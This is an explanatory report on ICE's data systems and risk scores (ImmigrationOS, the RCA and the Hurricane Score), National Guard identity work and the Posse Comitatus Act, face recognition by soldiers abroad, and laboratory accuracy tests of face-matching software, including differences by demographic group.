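Palantir makes a better case for the work than ICE does. On an internal page, it calls poor data "a significant risk" in immigration enforcement, because agencies keep fragmented records and do not fully trust them. The company says its software can update a person's record in near real time, including when their status changes in their favour. If that works, a grant of asylum could stop an arrest later the same day. Palantir also expected that "there will be failures in the removal operations process" even with its software.

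Outsiders can't yet tell how well the updating works. ICE and Palantir declined to disclose how many people ImmigrationOS tracks or whether it has safeguards against mistaken identity. Palantir did say that the system does not track US citizens who are relatives of undocumented immigrants, but that doesn't explain what happens to an immigrant's own record after naturalisation. Just Futures Law has sued ICE for the contracts and training material, which might show this.

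### The Risk Classification Assessment

Since 2013 ICE has used the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), a points system that recommends whether to detain people after arrest or release them while their cases continue. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes how it works.

ICE's Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) software takes criminal history from an FBI database and immigration history from ICE's own records. An officer interviews the detainee about family, work, housing, illness and similar matters, and adds the answers. The RCA first checks whether the law requires detention, as it does for people with certain convictions. It then rates the danger to the public and the risk of flight as low, medium or high, and combines the two ratings into a recommendation. The original version had four possible recommendations: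 detain without bond, detain with a suggested bond, release, or leave the decision to a supervisor. The officer agrees or gives reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Many detainees can then ask an immigration judge for release, but that can take weeks or months.

ICE removed two of the RCA's four recommendations. It dropped bond in February 2015, under President Obama, and release in June 2017, under President Trump, even for people with the lowest rating on both scales. ICE also changed the scoring so that, from 2015, the flight rating depended mainly on the date a person had entered the country and little on family and community ties. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020), which was the first to publish the RCA's method, concluded that political preferences drove the algorithm.

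Koulish and Evans examined 33,413 New York cases from 2013 to 2019, which the New York Civil Liberties Union had obtained through a records request. They focused on people ICE could legally release. ICE detained 60 per cent of them without bond in 2014, 92 per cent in 2015 and 98 per cent in 2018. Among people rated low for both danger and flight, the share was 35 per cent in 2014 and about two-thirds after the 2015 change. From 2017 it was between 80 and 100 per cent, and the rating made almost no difference to the outcome.

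These figures do not separate the effect of the software from that of a general change in policy. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) does this by comparing ICE decisions shortly before and after 5 June 2017, when the software stopped recommending release. The administration had issued its tougher enforcement instructions months earlier, so they alone would not explain a sudden change on that date. Hausman found that releases, including those on bond, fell from about 10 per cent of decisions to about 5 per cent. The new version recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, and officers followed its recommendations almost as often as before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who favoured release.

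Before the change, officers rejected the RCA's release recommendations well over half the time but virtually never rejected a recommendation to detain. Hausman suggests that this may be because ICE officers lack independence, since they answer to supervisors in a way that judges setting bail do not. He could not test for differences by nationality or race because the data lacked that information. He also could not separate the effect of removing the recommendation from the effect of changes ICE made to flight-risk scoring on the same day.

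Officers also influenced the software, because ICE judged the RCA partly by how often its staff overrode it and treated frequent disagreement as a fault in the tool. In New York, supervisors' override rate for people with a low danger rating rose from about 15 per cent in February 2017 to almost 40 per cent in May, then fell in June, after the RCA had stopped recommending release. A low override rate is therefore poor evidence that the ratings were right, since it can mean that ICE adjusted the software to suit its staff.

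ICE was still using the RCA in late 2025. A July directive from ICE (2025) lists it among the agency's current information systems. The US Department of Justice's *Notice of Certificate of Compliance* (2025), submitted to a court in November, includes a table of detained people with columns for public safety risk, flight risk and "RCA Final Decision".

ICE does not use the RCA consistently. It skipped the assessment for 43 per cent of detained noncitizens in the 2022 fiscal year and 33 per cent in 2023, according to a report by DHS's inspector general cited in the law journal of the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA, 2026). The RCA may also have little influence now, because field offices "no longer have the option to discretionarily release aliens", according to ICE's *Nationwide Hold Room Waiver* (2025), a June 2025 memo. Officers can still fill in the form, but under that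 policy a low rating would not lead to release.

### The Hurricane Score

The Hurricane Score estimates, on a scale of 1 to 5, the likelihood that someone ICE has released into its supervision programme will abscond. People in the programme report to ICE through tools such as GPS trackers or SmartLINK, a phone app that uses facial matching and can track location. Nearly 200,000 people were in the programme in late 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

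DHS's *Hurricane Score*, the tool's inventory entry, lists it as deployed and dates it to February 2019. ICE built the model itself and trained it on closed cases from the same programme. DHS describes a quasi-binomial classifier, a statistical model that normally works like this: it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a total z, and converts z into a probability with

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

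The software then reports a category from 1 to 5. DHS does not give the weights or the cut-off points, so an officer or lawyer who sees a 4 cannot tell whether it means a 10 per cent or a 60 per cent risk.

The score's inputs include age and sex, along with information about the case and the person's conduct. A DHS official quoted by Fortune also listed the number of violations, the time spent in the programme and whether the person has a travel document. An identity check can affect the score if ICE counts a failed check-in as a violation. If SmartLINK did not recognise someone's face and the officer recorded a missed appointment, the person would appear more likely to flee. Neither source establishes how ICE records such failures.

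Officers may use the Hurricane Score, with other information, when deciding whether to tighten or relax supervision. DHS says the score helps them review thousands of cases consistently and may reveal patterns they would miss. The official stressed that it does not decide detention, deportation or surveillance. DHS classifies the score as high-impact and accepts that a wrong score could lead to stricter requirements for someone. It reports that ICE has tested the model and monitors it, and that its chief AI officer has reviewed it. In the entry, DHS gives no accuracy figure and states that law, operational limits or government guidance rules out an appeal.

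The Hurricane Score and the RCA give different kinds of advice at different stages, but critics sometimes treat them as one system. The article in AILA's journal, for example, uses the inspector general's findings about the RCA to argue that officers defer too readily to the Hurricane Score. Officers might do so, but the RCA figures are weak evidence of it. The Hurricane Score needs a separate study of what officers did after seeing each score.

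A newer contract extends prediction to people outside ICE custody or supervision. In September 2026 ICE was days away from starting work with a Thomson Reuters subsidiary on a $125 million service to monitor a million people. The service is meant to identify potential crime and fraud before they happen, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters*. The idea predates the present administration's second term, since the contractor CACI ran a monitoring service of similar size from September 2020 to March 2025. Wilkinson's article does not establish whether the new service will give each person a score, and DHS declined to discuss the service's safeguards.

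### Reading and checking documents

An officer's software can check the two lines of 44 characters at the bottom of a passport's photo page, which repeat the holder's name, nationality, birth date and passport number. Some of these items have a check digit. To calculate it, software multiplies the characters' values by 7, 3 and 1 in turn, adds the results and keeps the last digit of the sum. For a birth date of 12 August 1974, written 740812, the sum is 49 + 12 + 0 + 56 + 3 + 2 = 122, so the check digit is 2. If a camera misreads the 8 as a 3, the sum drops to 87, which doesn't match the check digit. This catches misreadings but does little against a careful forger, who can do the same calculation.

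The chip in a modern passport is much harder to fake. The issuing government signs the chip's data with a secret digital key, and a reader with the matching public certificate can detect any later change. The officer still has to compare the holder with the photo, because a thief can carry a genuine passport. An ordinary American driving licence has no such chip, and a person stopped on a bicycle in Chicago is more likely to have a licence than a passport.

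Software can also check a photograph of a card for signs of forgery by comparing its layout, typefaces and patterns with those of genuine cards. A phone picture loses some of the best evidence, such as raised printing and marks that appear only under ultraviolet light. Laboratories have tested how well such programs work, but those tests do not show whether officers have them.

There is little public evidence of deployment. ICE's phone app can read text without a chip reader or a forgery detector. Nextgov found a "Passport Anomaly Model" among the law-enforcement tools in DHS's 2025 inventory, but the name could refer to software that looks for altered passports or for unusual travel. The tools on that list are also at different stages of deployment, so the listing does not establish that officers have a working forgery detector.

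### When the status record is wrong

USCIS runs a service called SAVE, which agencies use to look up legal status, mainly to decide whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit. Naturalisation is a common cause of status errors in such lookups, because after USCIS makes someone a citizen, another agency's records may show the old status until somebody updates them.

In Oregon, Kasubhai warned that ELITE's underlying data could be inaccurate and could direct agents towards people who were lawfully in the country. The testimony about naturalised citizens suggests that a map marking every past contact with the immigration system can make a citizen look like a lead even when their records are correct. Updating the status field would help only if ELITE then removed the person from the map, or at least showed the officer that they were a citizen.

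Neither the testimony nor Palantir's internal page gives the number of citizens whom ICE's systems list as noncitizens. Counting wrongful arrests would not give this number, because many people with a wrong record never meet an officer, and some wrongful arrests have other causes. It would be better to check a random sample of the people on the map against naturalisation and passport records. The sample would also have to include people who became citizens as children through a parent, since they may have no naturalisation record of their own.

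Errors are harder to correct once a record has been copied to another agency. Kimery (2026) reports that court records from Maine show how ICE's data on a person can feed CBP's border screening (*ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*). If ICE corrects its own file but the correction does not reach CBP, the person could face the same question the next time they return from abroad.

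## Identity checks by soldiers and militarised police

No public record shows American soldiers running a face search during the immigration deployments of 2025 and 2026. The identity work that the Pentagon and the state Guards described was fingerprinting, photographing and swabbing people ICE had already arrested. But Guard units in Texas and Florida hold agreements whose terms could make some members eligible to use the face-scanning app ICE has built for local police. Israeli soldiers in the West Bank have been scanning faces for years.

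### Office work at ICE facilities

DHS originally wanted soldiers to do much more. MPR News (2025) reported that it asked for 20,000 National Guard members in May 2025. Up to 3,500 would work on a task called "Attempt to Locate — Fugitives", up to 10,000 would transport people, and 1,000 would translate documents, help with interviews and do similar jobs. Soldiers looking for fugitives would have needed a way to confirm that they had found the right person. The Pentagon had not approved the request by early June, and the deployments to ICE facilities it announced that summer were much smaller.

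Initially, 700 troops went to Florida, Texas and Louisiana for logistics and "administrative and clerical functions", according to The Daily Beast. In August, a deployment of up to 1,700 Guard members to 19 states was announced, to last until mid-November. *National Guard to assist immigration law enforcement in 19 states* (Heuer, 2025) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying that the work "may include" collecting personal data, fingerprinting, DNA swabbing and photographing people in ICE custody.

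Florida gave the most detail. Its National Guard planned to place 200 members in nine ICE offices, replacing 200 Marines, and the first 25 arrived on 5 August. Guard spokesman William Manley expected them to do clerical work, fingerprinting, DNA swabbing, photography and transport support, according to Lex News Media's *National Guard to fingerprint, DNA swab immigrant detainees to help ICE* (2025).

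All of these statements describe plans. NOTUS's *DHS Memo Sought to Deputize National Guard for Immigration Arrests*, from August 2026, confirms that Guard troops went on to help with "background immigration work", but gives no count of the fingerprints or photographs they took. Soldiers very likely fingerprinted detainees, given that several officials independently named the task and the troops did arrive, but the number of people they processed is unknown.

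Fingerprinting at an ICE office can itself be an AI-assisted identity check. Detainees' prints are usually taken to be searched against stored records, so a soldier who scans them may start an automated search without choosing to. If a soldier attaches a photograph to the wrong detainee's file and ICE adds it to a searchable gallery, the error could cause misidentifications years later. No such case is known, but the risk is a reason to train the people who do the clerical work as carefully as the people who use the app.

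A DNA swab is no use for an identity check on the spot, because a laboratory has to process it first.

### Soldiers alongside officers

Troops also worked away from ICE's offices. In June 2025 the president placed about 4,000 California National Guard soldiers under federal command in Los Angeles and sent about 700 Marines. US Northern Command, which runs military operations in North America, said that soldiers "can and have accompanied ICE on missions" but took no part in the operations, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. On that account, a soldier might guard an ICE officer who was scanning someone's face but would not do the scan.

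The Florida Guard may have come closer to enforcement. ACLU's *Deputized for Disaster* (2026) describes an operation in which officers asked workers to show their papers. A legal observer trained by the organisation found Guard personnel there alongside ICE and Florida police. In September 2025, ICE (2025) named the Florida National Guard among its partners in a week of operations in central Florida that led to more than 400 arrests. Neither account establishes whether the soldiers questioned people or did other work, such as driving vans.

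Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, was more categorical in December 2025. He said in the committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Administration’s Deployment of the National Guard* (2025) that Guard members in American cities serve "purely in support roles, never crossing the line into law enforcement functions". He was defending the deployments in an opening statement, so his claim describes policy more than it shows what happened on every shift. It also fits the big-city missions better than it fits Florida and Texas, where the Guard had signed agreements to carry out law enforcement functions.

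Soldiers did detain people on the Mexican border. In spring 2025 the administration turned strips of land in New Mexico and Texas into "National Defense Areas", which legally belong to nearby military bases. Anyone who crosses the border there is also trespassing on a base, and soldiers may hold trespassers until the Border Patrol or another law enforcement agency takes over. Northern Command announced the first such detentions in June 2025. Soldiers can hold people simply for being in one of these zones, so they do not need to know who someone is and can leave the identity check to the Border Patrol.

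The president deployed about 2,000 Guard members to Washington, D.C., in August 2025. Defense One's *How Trump’s DC takeover could supercharge surveillance* describes the surveillance that could follow and cites the military intelligence aircraft and Predator drones that authorities flew during the protests of 2020. The city ended a face recognition pilot in 2021, after police had used it to identify a protester, but local bans of this kind do not bind federal or military forces. The article does not show that any soldier used face recognition.

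### Federal and state command

The main legal limit is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which forbids using the federal military to "execute the laws" unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly authorises it. Congress has also required the Pentagon to bar its personnel from directly participating in searches, seizures and arrests, with exceptions.

Neither rule mentions identity checks, so a court would have to decide whether they count as administrative help or as executing the law. Fingerprinting a person whom ICE has already arrested is fairly easy to defend as administrative help. Scanning a stranger on the street to decide whether ICE should arrest them looks much more like executing the law. It would be harder to classify a search run by a soldier at a desk on a photo sent by an ICE officer.

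Whether the Act applies to members of the National Guard depends first on who commands them. A member on "Title 10" status, named after a part of the US Code, serves under the president, and the Act applies. A member doing the same job alongside them on "Title 32" status serves under the governor, usually with federal money, and the Act does not apply. Governors can also call up the Guard on purely state duty.

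The 2025 deployments followed this division. The 700 troops the Pentagon sent to the three southern states were on Title 10 status and were limited to logistics and paperwork. The Guard members who came in August were on Title 32 status, and sources told CNN, in a report carried by KVIA, that they would do some hands-on work, such as fingerprinting and mouth swabs. The Posse Comitatus Act is a plausible reason for replacing Florida's Marines with Guard members, though officials may simply have wanted the Marines back.

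The states had less control over the troops than the term "state command" suggests. ICE's leaders would "direct" the troops, according to a memo quoted by The Intercept (2025), although the Pentagon maintained that the states controlled them. If a soldier's fingerprinting went wrong, a detainee would struggle to know whether to complain to ICE or to the governor.

### The Supreme Court's decision on Illinois

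In October 2025 President Trump called 300 members of the Illinois National Guard into federal service to protect federal staff and property around Chicago, and federalised Texas Guard members joined them. He relied on a statute that allows this when the president cannot execute federal law "with the regular forces". The government took "regular forces" to mean civilian officers such as ICE agents, who were meeting resistance in Chicago. Under that reading, trouble at one ICE building could be enough for the president to call up the Guard.

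On 23 December 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this reading in *Trump v. Illinois*. The majority concluded that "regular forces" probably means the regular military. The test is then whether the president is unable to execute the laws even with the military, which makes sense only where the military may lawfully execute them. The Posse Comitatus Act makes such situations exceptional.

The government had named no statute that made an exception for Illinois and relied on the president's inherent power to protect federal personnel and property. But it had also long maintained that such protection is not "executing the laws", and that soldiers could therefore do it without breaking the Act. The majority found it hard to see how the same guard duty could count as executing the laws under one statute but not the other. It therefore left in place the lower court's order against deploying the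 troops.

Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that, on the majority's reasoning, Guard members called up under this statute might arrest and process immigrants but could not do the protective work for which they are better suited. He meant this as a criticism, and the majority did not endorse soldiers making arrests. Still, the objection has some force for identity checks, because processing an immigrant includes finding out who they are and is closer to executing the law than guarding a building is.

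The ruling is preliminary and fairly narrow. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result but not with all the reasoning, noted that it does not address the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops against serious unrest, or the president's claimed power to protect federal property with regular soldiers. He thought the ruling could even lead presidents to use the regular military more. Just Security, a legal journal, agrees that both options remain available but argues that the majority's reasoning creates new obstacles to using them. The ruling also did not concern Guard members under a governor's command, who were the ones fingerprinting detainees.

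American Oversight's *DHS Memo Lays Out Dubious Legal Roadmap for Sidestepping Posse Comitatus Act* (2026) describes another possible route, which DHS lawyers had already proposed in an April 2025 memo to state attorneys general. The president would take Guard members into federal service, and DHS would then appoint them as immigration officers under an immigration statute. The lawyers argued that Guard members serving outside their home states become, in effect, federal employees, whom DHS can appoint this way. Critics say Congress never meant the statute as a way around the Posse Comitatus Act.

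Legal experts cited in *DHS memo shows Trump administration explored using National Guard in immigration enforcement* (Tubman, 2026) say the theory has never come before a court. NOTUS found no reports of Guard members making immigration arrests under it. The Illinois decision makes it harder for the president to call up the Guard under the same statute, though other statutes might work. If the plan went ahead, the soldiers would have the powers of immigration officers, and ICE could argue that they should carry Mobile Fortify like its own staff.

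### Guard units with 287(g) agreements

*The 287(g) Wave* (2026), AI Analytics' copy of ICE's July 2026 list, shows three state military forces with Task Force 287(g) agreements: the Texas National Guard, the Florida National Guard and the Florida State Guard. The Florida State Guard is a separate volunteer force that answers only to the governor.

Texas soldiers already had some immigration powers under a separate agreement the state made with CBP in early 2025. It allows them to make immigration arrests if they stay in contact with a CBP official, by phone or radio if necessary (Army Times, 2025). The ILRC (2025), an immigrant rights organisation, reads it as allowing soldiers to stop people in the street and demand to know their immigration status. The agreement depends on a federal finding of a "mass influx" of migrants, which lapses after 60 days unless the government renews it. The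 Texas Observer's *Texas Police Are Slowly Joining What Could Be a ‘Giant ICE Army’* noted that the 287(g) agreement has no such condition and could apply far from the border.

ICE's *Memorandum of Agreement 287(g) Task Force Model* (2025), which the Texas Guard signed in April, gives selected soldiers immigration enforcement powers after training and an exam. They may question anyone they believe to be a noncitizen about that person's right to be in the country, make some arrests without a warrant, take fingerprints and photographs, and prepare the papers that start a deportation case. A soldier in the field must contact an ICE supervisor when using these powers, or "as soon as is practicable thereafter", so the supervisor may learn of a mistaken arrest only after it has happened.

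The agreement also contains a safeguard that could catch some errors. Whenever possible, the Guard must check suspects' identities, addresses and phone numbers with ICE and search for warrants and criminal history before taking action. This works best for planned arrests, because a soldier who has just stopped a stranger has no name to send.

On paper, these soldiers would probably qualify for the ICE Task Force Module, the app for local partners. ICE designed it for officers in the 287(g) programme, and the Texas agreement requires every candidate to qualify for access to "appropriate DHS and ICE databases/systems and associated applications". That wording is broad enough to cover a phone app, but it does not mention face recognition and may be standard language about computer accounts. No public document shows that ICE has given the app to a Guard unit.

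Their eligibility also depends on an awkward definition of "law enforcement agency". ICE admits only law enforcement agencies to the programme and expects Task Force candidates to have two years of experience as law enforcement officers, according to its *Delegation of Immigration Authority Section 287g INA* (2025). The Texas agreement avoids these restrictions by calling the Guard a "Law Enforcement Agency" and setting the experience condition at two years of work for such an agency. Read literally, this would make a Guard mechanic with two years of service eligible, though ICE can reject any candidate and might well reject that one.

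The agreement would be of little use outside Texas. It covers work within the Guard's jurisdiction, and 287(g) applies to state and local officers, so the Texas soldiers whom the president federalised and sent to Chicago almost certainly could not have relied on the agreement.

A signed agreement is also weak evidence that an agency is using it. In spring 2025 the Texas Observer described the new Task Force agreements as "largely just paper", because ICE had not made the training widely available. In Florida, 109 of the 272 agencies with Task Force agreements had still made no arrests under them as of June 2026, according to the Florida Department of Law Enforcement's *Immigration — Agency Data Summary* (2026).

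The same figures give a rough upper limit on the Florida Guard's role. Nine state agencies had 3,580 officers with immigration credentials, and 3,444 of them worked for five civilian departments, led by the one that runs the highway patrol. The other four agencies had 136 in total, so the Guard had at most 136 credentialed members if the department counts it as a state agency; otherwise, the figures don't cover its soldiers.

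### Israel: face recognition by soldiers

The clearest example of soldiers running face searches themselves is Israel's use of them in the West Bank, although this is occupied territory and so not domestic enforcement in the ordinary sense. In November 2021 the Washington Post reported, partly from former soldiers' testimony, that troops on patrol were photographing Palestinians with a phone app called Blue Wolf. The app searched a military database and showed a colour indicating whether to let the person go, detain them or arrest them. Units competed for prizes by taking the most photographs, so much of the effort went into adding faces to the database.

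*Automated Apartheid* (Amnesty International, 2023) described another system, Red Wolf, at checkpoints in Hebron. A camera scans people as they enter, and software compares their faces with a database that holds only Palestinians. If the software does not recognise someone, a soldier can link the face to the person's identity card so that the system recognises them next time.

Facial recognition should be more accurate at a checkpoint because people pass the camera one at a time, many of them every day, and a gallery of local residents can be far smaller than the 200 million images behind Mobile Fortify. But a false negative is more serious there. On an American street it may lead to further questions, whereas Amnesty reported that Red Wolf can stop a person without a record from passing, even if they live on the other side.

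The army governs the West Bank through military orders and relies on its security powers there. It described its work to the Post as routine security operations and declined to discuss its capabilities. Amnesty argues that the system breaches international law because it singles out one population and restricts its movement. Neither the Post nor Amnesty gives an error rate.

Some evidence of errors comes from Gaza, during open war. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Israeli forces were using face recognition there, and an officer told the paper that it had sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants. The technology picked out the poet Mosab Abu Toha at a checkpoint, and soldiers held him for two days. He said he had no ties to Hamas.

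### France and Greece: a gendarmerie and a handheld device

France's Gendarmerie nationale has military status but uses face recognition mainly to investigate crimes. Gendarmes and civilian police share a criminal records file, the TAJ, which contains millions of photographs. Investigators can search it with a picture of an unknown suspect. The legal basis is much clearer than in the American or Israeli cases because the code of criminal procedure expressly allows photographs in the file to support face recognition.

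The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net challenged that article, but the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected the challenge in April 2022, accepting that investigators could not realistically compare so many photographs by hand. A 2022 French Senate report counted roughly 600,000 of these searches in the previous year, most of them by the civilian police. That figure does not show how many searches found the right person.

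Greece comes closest to the American street check, although its police are a civilian force (they absorbed the old gendarmerie in 1984). In 2019 the Hellenic Police ordered at least 1,000 handheld devices from Intracom Telecom, with the EU paying three-quarters of the cost. Officers were to use them during stops to scan faces and fingerprints and compare the results with police and immigration databases. Greek police can take people without documents to a station to identify them, so a quick check on the street could spare some people hours of waiting. It could also lead officers to stop more people, since each stop would take less time.

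Human Rights Watch and the Greek group Homo Digitalis argued in 2022 that the programme lacked a proper legal basis. EU law allows police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary and authorised by national law, and the two groups doubted that a general power to check documents was enough. Greece's data protection authority had opened an investigation in August 2020, before the devices were in routine use.

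## Laboratory tests of face matching and document checks

Agencies that scan faces on the street have published almost no error rates, so most public figures come from laboratories. NIST compares algorithms from many companies on photos from government files. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tests individual products for the police, using some photos that imitate the ones officers take with a phone. Both found that the best software makes very few mistakes with good photos. The results depend heavily on the threshold, the gallery and the picture, and the threshold for Mobile Fortify is unknown.

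### How NIST tests a search

Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on photos they have not seen. For a one-to-many test, NIST first builds a gallery, the largest of which holds police mugshots of 12 million people. It then searches the gallery with new photos, some of people who are in it and some of people who are not. This gives two error rates:

false positive rate = searches of absent people that return a candidate ÷ all searches of absent people

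false negative rate = searches of enrolled people that miss the right record ÷ all searches of enrolled people

False positive and false negative rates both change with the threshold, and each developer scores matches on its own scale. NIST therefore sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.3 per cent of searches for people who are not in the database return a match. It then compares the algorithms' false negative rates at those thresholds, as the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* explains.

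Companies usually advertise only the false negative rate. An algorithm that misses 0.06 per cent of enrolled people in this test also wrongly matches 0.3 per cent of people who are not enrolled to a stranger. The second figure is more worrying for somebody stopped on the street. NIST uses 0.3 per cent as a common measuring point, but agencies can choose another. NIST's Patrick Grother notes in slides on the tests that the system's owner sets the threshold "to implement a policy".

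Some published figures come from searches with no threshold. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), a study of airport searches, calls these "investigation" and reserves "identification" for searches with a threshold. An investigation test measures only whether the right person comes first in the list, which is easier than also scoring above a threshold. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, the vendor's account of the March 2023 results, reports that in searches of 12 million mugshots the company's algorithm missed 0.65 per cent of people at the usual threshold but only 0.13 per cent without one.

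NIST has also compared mugshots with webcam pictures and side views, as well as with other mugshots, and visa photos with pictures from border lanes and kiosks. Other tests pair photos taken at least ten or twelve years apart. An earlier round, reported in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), also used 2.5 million pictures by photojournalists and amateurs. Many of the harder tests use a gallery of 1.6 million, far smaller than the 200 million images cited in Mobile Fortify's manuals.

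### The newest results for NEC and its rivals

NEC, which supplies the matching software behind ICE's app, announced in March 2026 that it had placed first in NIST's one-to-many test with an error rate of 0.06 per cent (NEC, 2026). A year earlier, NEC had defined the error rate as the false negative rate with 12 million mugshots, at a false positive rate of 0.3 per cent (JCN Newswire, 2025). If the 2026 figure uses the same definition, NEC's algorithm missed about six enrolled people in 10,000.

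The best algorithm in March 2023 missed 0.12 per cent on that measure, so the lowest error rate has halved in three years. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gave NEC an error rate of 0.15 per cent in July 2024, but at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, so that figure is not directly comparable with the others.

NEC may no longer rank first. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned competitor, announced in August that it ranked first in every mugshot test, including the one with 12 million people. It also claimed first place in matching visa photos to border photos, with more than 40 per cent fewer errors than its 2025 entry. Such a large gain in about a year suggests that matching border photos still had plenty of room for improvement.

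Face matching algorithms have improved greatly since 2014. In an example from Grother's slides, two algorithms from that year, one of them NEC's, failed to match two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly, with scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. Error rates from before about 2020 are therefore a poor guide to current products, though an agency can keep using an old product for years.

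Mugshots are relatively easy for the software to match because the person faces the camera against a plain background, in even light, and the photographer can try again. The harder NIST tests are closer to a street stop. Innovatrics, another vendor, describes one of them as matching "low-quality webcam images" to mugshots, and ROC (2025) describes another as comparing visa application photos with live pictures from the border. Even these tests involve a fixed camera, and usually a person who knows where to look.

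British tests on street video suggest how much accuracy can fall. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used recordings of volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff. With a gallery of 180,000 photos and a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, Corsight's software recognised the volunteers on 89 per cent of their walks. On still photos of the same volunteers, software from Idemia found the right person every time. The products differ, so the difference between video and still photos may not explain the whole gap, but a miss rate of one in nine is far higher than six in 10,000.

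The rate also varied by day and place. It was 84 per cent on one July day in Oxford Street and 93 per cent on another at Piccadilly Circus, partly because the mix of volunteers changed from day to day. All the filming took place in bright, sunny weather, and the organisers had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached. Matching faces would probably have been harder on a winter evening.

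### A perfect score on British police photos

Britain's Home Office plans to use the Idemia algorithm in a national matching service and may let officers search from their phones. To test the algorithm, the National Physical Laboratory took photos of 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies but including some police cadets, and added them to a gallery of about 180,000 custody photos from London's Metropolitan Police. It ran 3,513 searches with the volunteers' photos in the gallery and 3,914 without them.

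The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981, and the highest score for a stranger was 3,051. Any threshold between these scores, such as 3,500, therefore gave no false matches and no missed matches. This is an excellent result, with two qualifications.

The volunteers included a pair of identical twins. The software never confused them when both were in the gallery. But when it compared one twin with the other, the scores fell within the range for two photos of the same person, and the laboratory left those comparisons out of the false positive count. A search for one twin could therefore return the other if only the second twin was on file.

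The test also included too few searches to rule out a low false positive rate. With no false positives in 3,914 independent searches, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,300, by the usual 95 per cent standard. The uncertainty is greater here because each volunteer supplied about ten of the searches, so they were not independent. A false positive rate of one in 1,300 would be tolerable with a gallery of 180,000 photos but alarming with 200 million, since the larger gallery offers about 1,100 times as many chances to match a stranger.

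The scores suggest that a good algorithm can remain accurate with a very large gallery if the photos are good and the operator chooses a high threshold. Raising the threshold from 1,860 to 2,343 cut false positives from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. If every further 480 points or so also cut them tenfold, a threshold near 4,300 would hold false positives to one in a thousand even with 200 million photos. It would reject few correct matches, because 99 per cent of them scored above 6,040. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, and it would fail for twins and perhaps for other close relatives, who would be numerous in a gallery that size.

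Research on gallery size supports the need for that higher threshold. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which the highest score for a stranger rose as the gallery grew, while scores for correct matches stayed about the same. The paper adds that the number of people from the same demographic group matters most, so doubling the number of men in a gallery hardly affects searches for women.

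### Differences by sex, age and ethnicity

The National Physical Laboratory has also tested the older Cognitec software that British police use to search their national database. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), found that the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But scores for strangers overlapped with scores for correct matches, so any threshold would accept some strangers, reject some correct matches, or both.

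The table gives the share of searches for people not in the photo database that returned a photo of someone else. Each of the three products searched about 180,000 photos. Their thresholds are on different scales.

| Product and threshold | All | Asian | Black | White | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec 5.5 at 0.8 | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| Cognitec 5.5 at 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
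| Idemia at 2,010 | 5.0% | 6.3% | 6.6% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 3.6% |
| Idemia at 3,500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Corsight Apollo 4 at 40 | 2.9% | 3.3% | 7.0% | 0.3% | 10.2% | 3.1% |
| Corsight Apollo 4 at 55 | 0.17% | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

At a low threshold, every product returned a stranger most often for Black women, but the size of the gap varied widely. At a threshold of 0.8, Cognitec returned a stranger more than a hundred times as often for Black volunteers as for white ones. Idemia did so almost twice as often, a difference that could be due to chance.

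Raising the threshold removed the false positives, but with Cognitec it shifted the disparity to false negatives. At 0.9, the software missed 2 per cent of Asian, 9 per cent of white and 13 per cent of Black volunteers who were in the gallery. The rate was highest for Black men, at 17 per cent, although they had very few false positives at 0.8. An operator who checks only false positives could easily overlook the disparity in misses.

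The miss rates of Idemia's software differed between groups only at thresholds far above the useful range. At a threshold of 7,727, it found 96.4 per cent of men and 93.6 per cent of women. No operator needs a threshold that high for a gallery of 180,000 photos, but one with a much larger gallery or worse photos might move towards it.

False positive rates also varied with age. They were highest for people aged 21 to 29 with all three products, and generally low for those over 42. With Cognitec at 0.8, the rates were 5.2 per cent for the younger group and 0.1 per cent for the older one. This may be because the custody photos include fewer older people, so a woman of 60 has fewer strangers of her own age to resemble.

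The three tests used the same volunteers, so their results are not independent confirmations of the same pattern. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and a few people with many look-alikes in the gallery could raise the average for the whole group. At Corsight's threshold of 55, three volunteers caused all seven false alerts. The laboratory was right to call the differences at that setting statistically insignificant. The sample was too small to show a difference, and there may have been none.

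The laboratory judges fairness by practical effect, which depends partly on the number of photos in the gallery. British police guidance suggests that live face recognition should falsely flag fewer than one passer-by in 1,000. With 18,000 photos and a threshold of 50, Corsight would falsely flag about one passer-by in 1,900 overall, which meets that standard, but about one in 375 Black women, which does not. With 1,800 photos, it would meet the standard both overall and for Black women.

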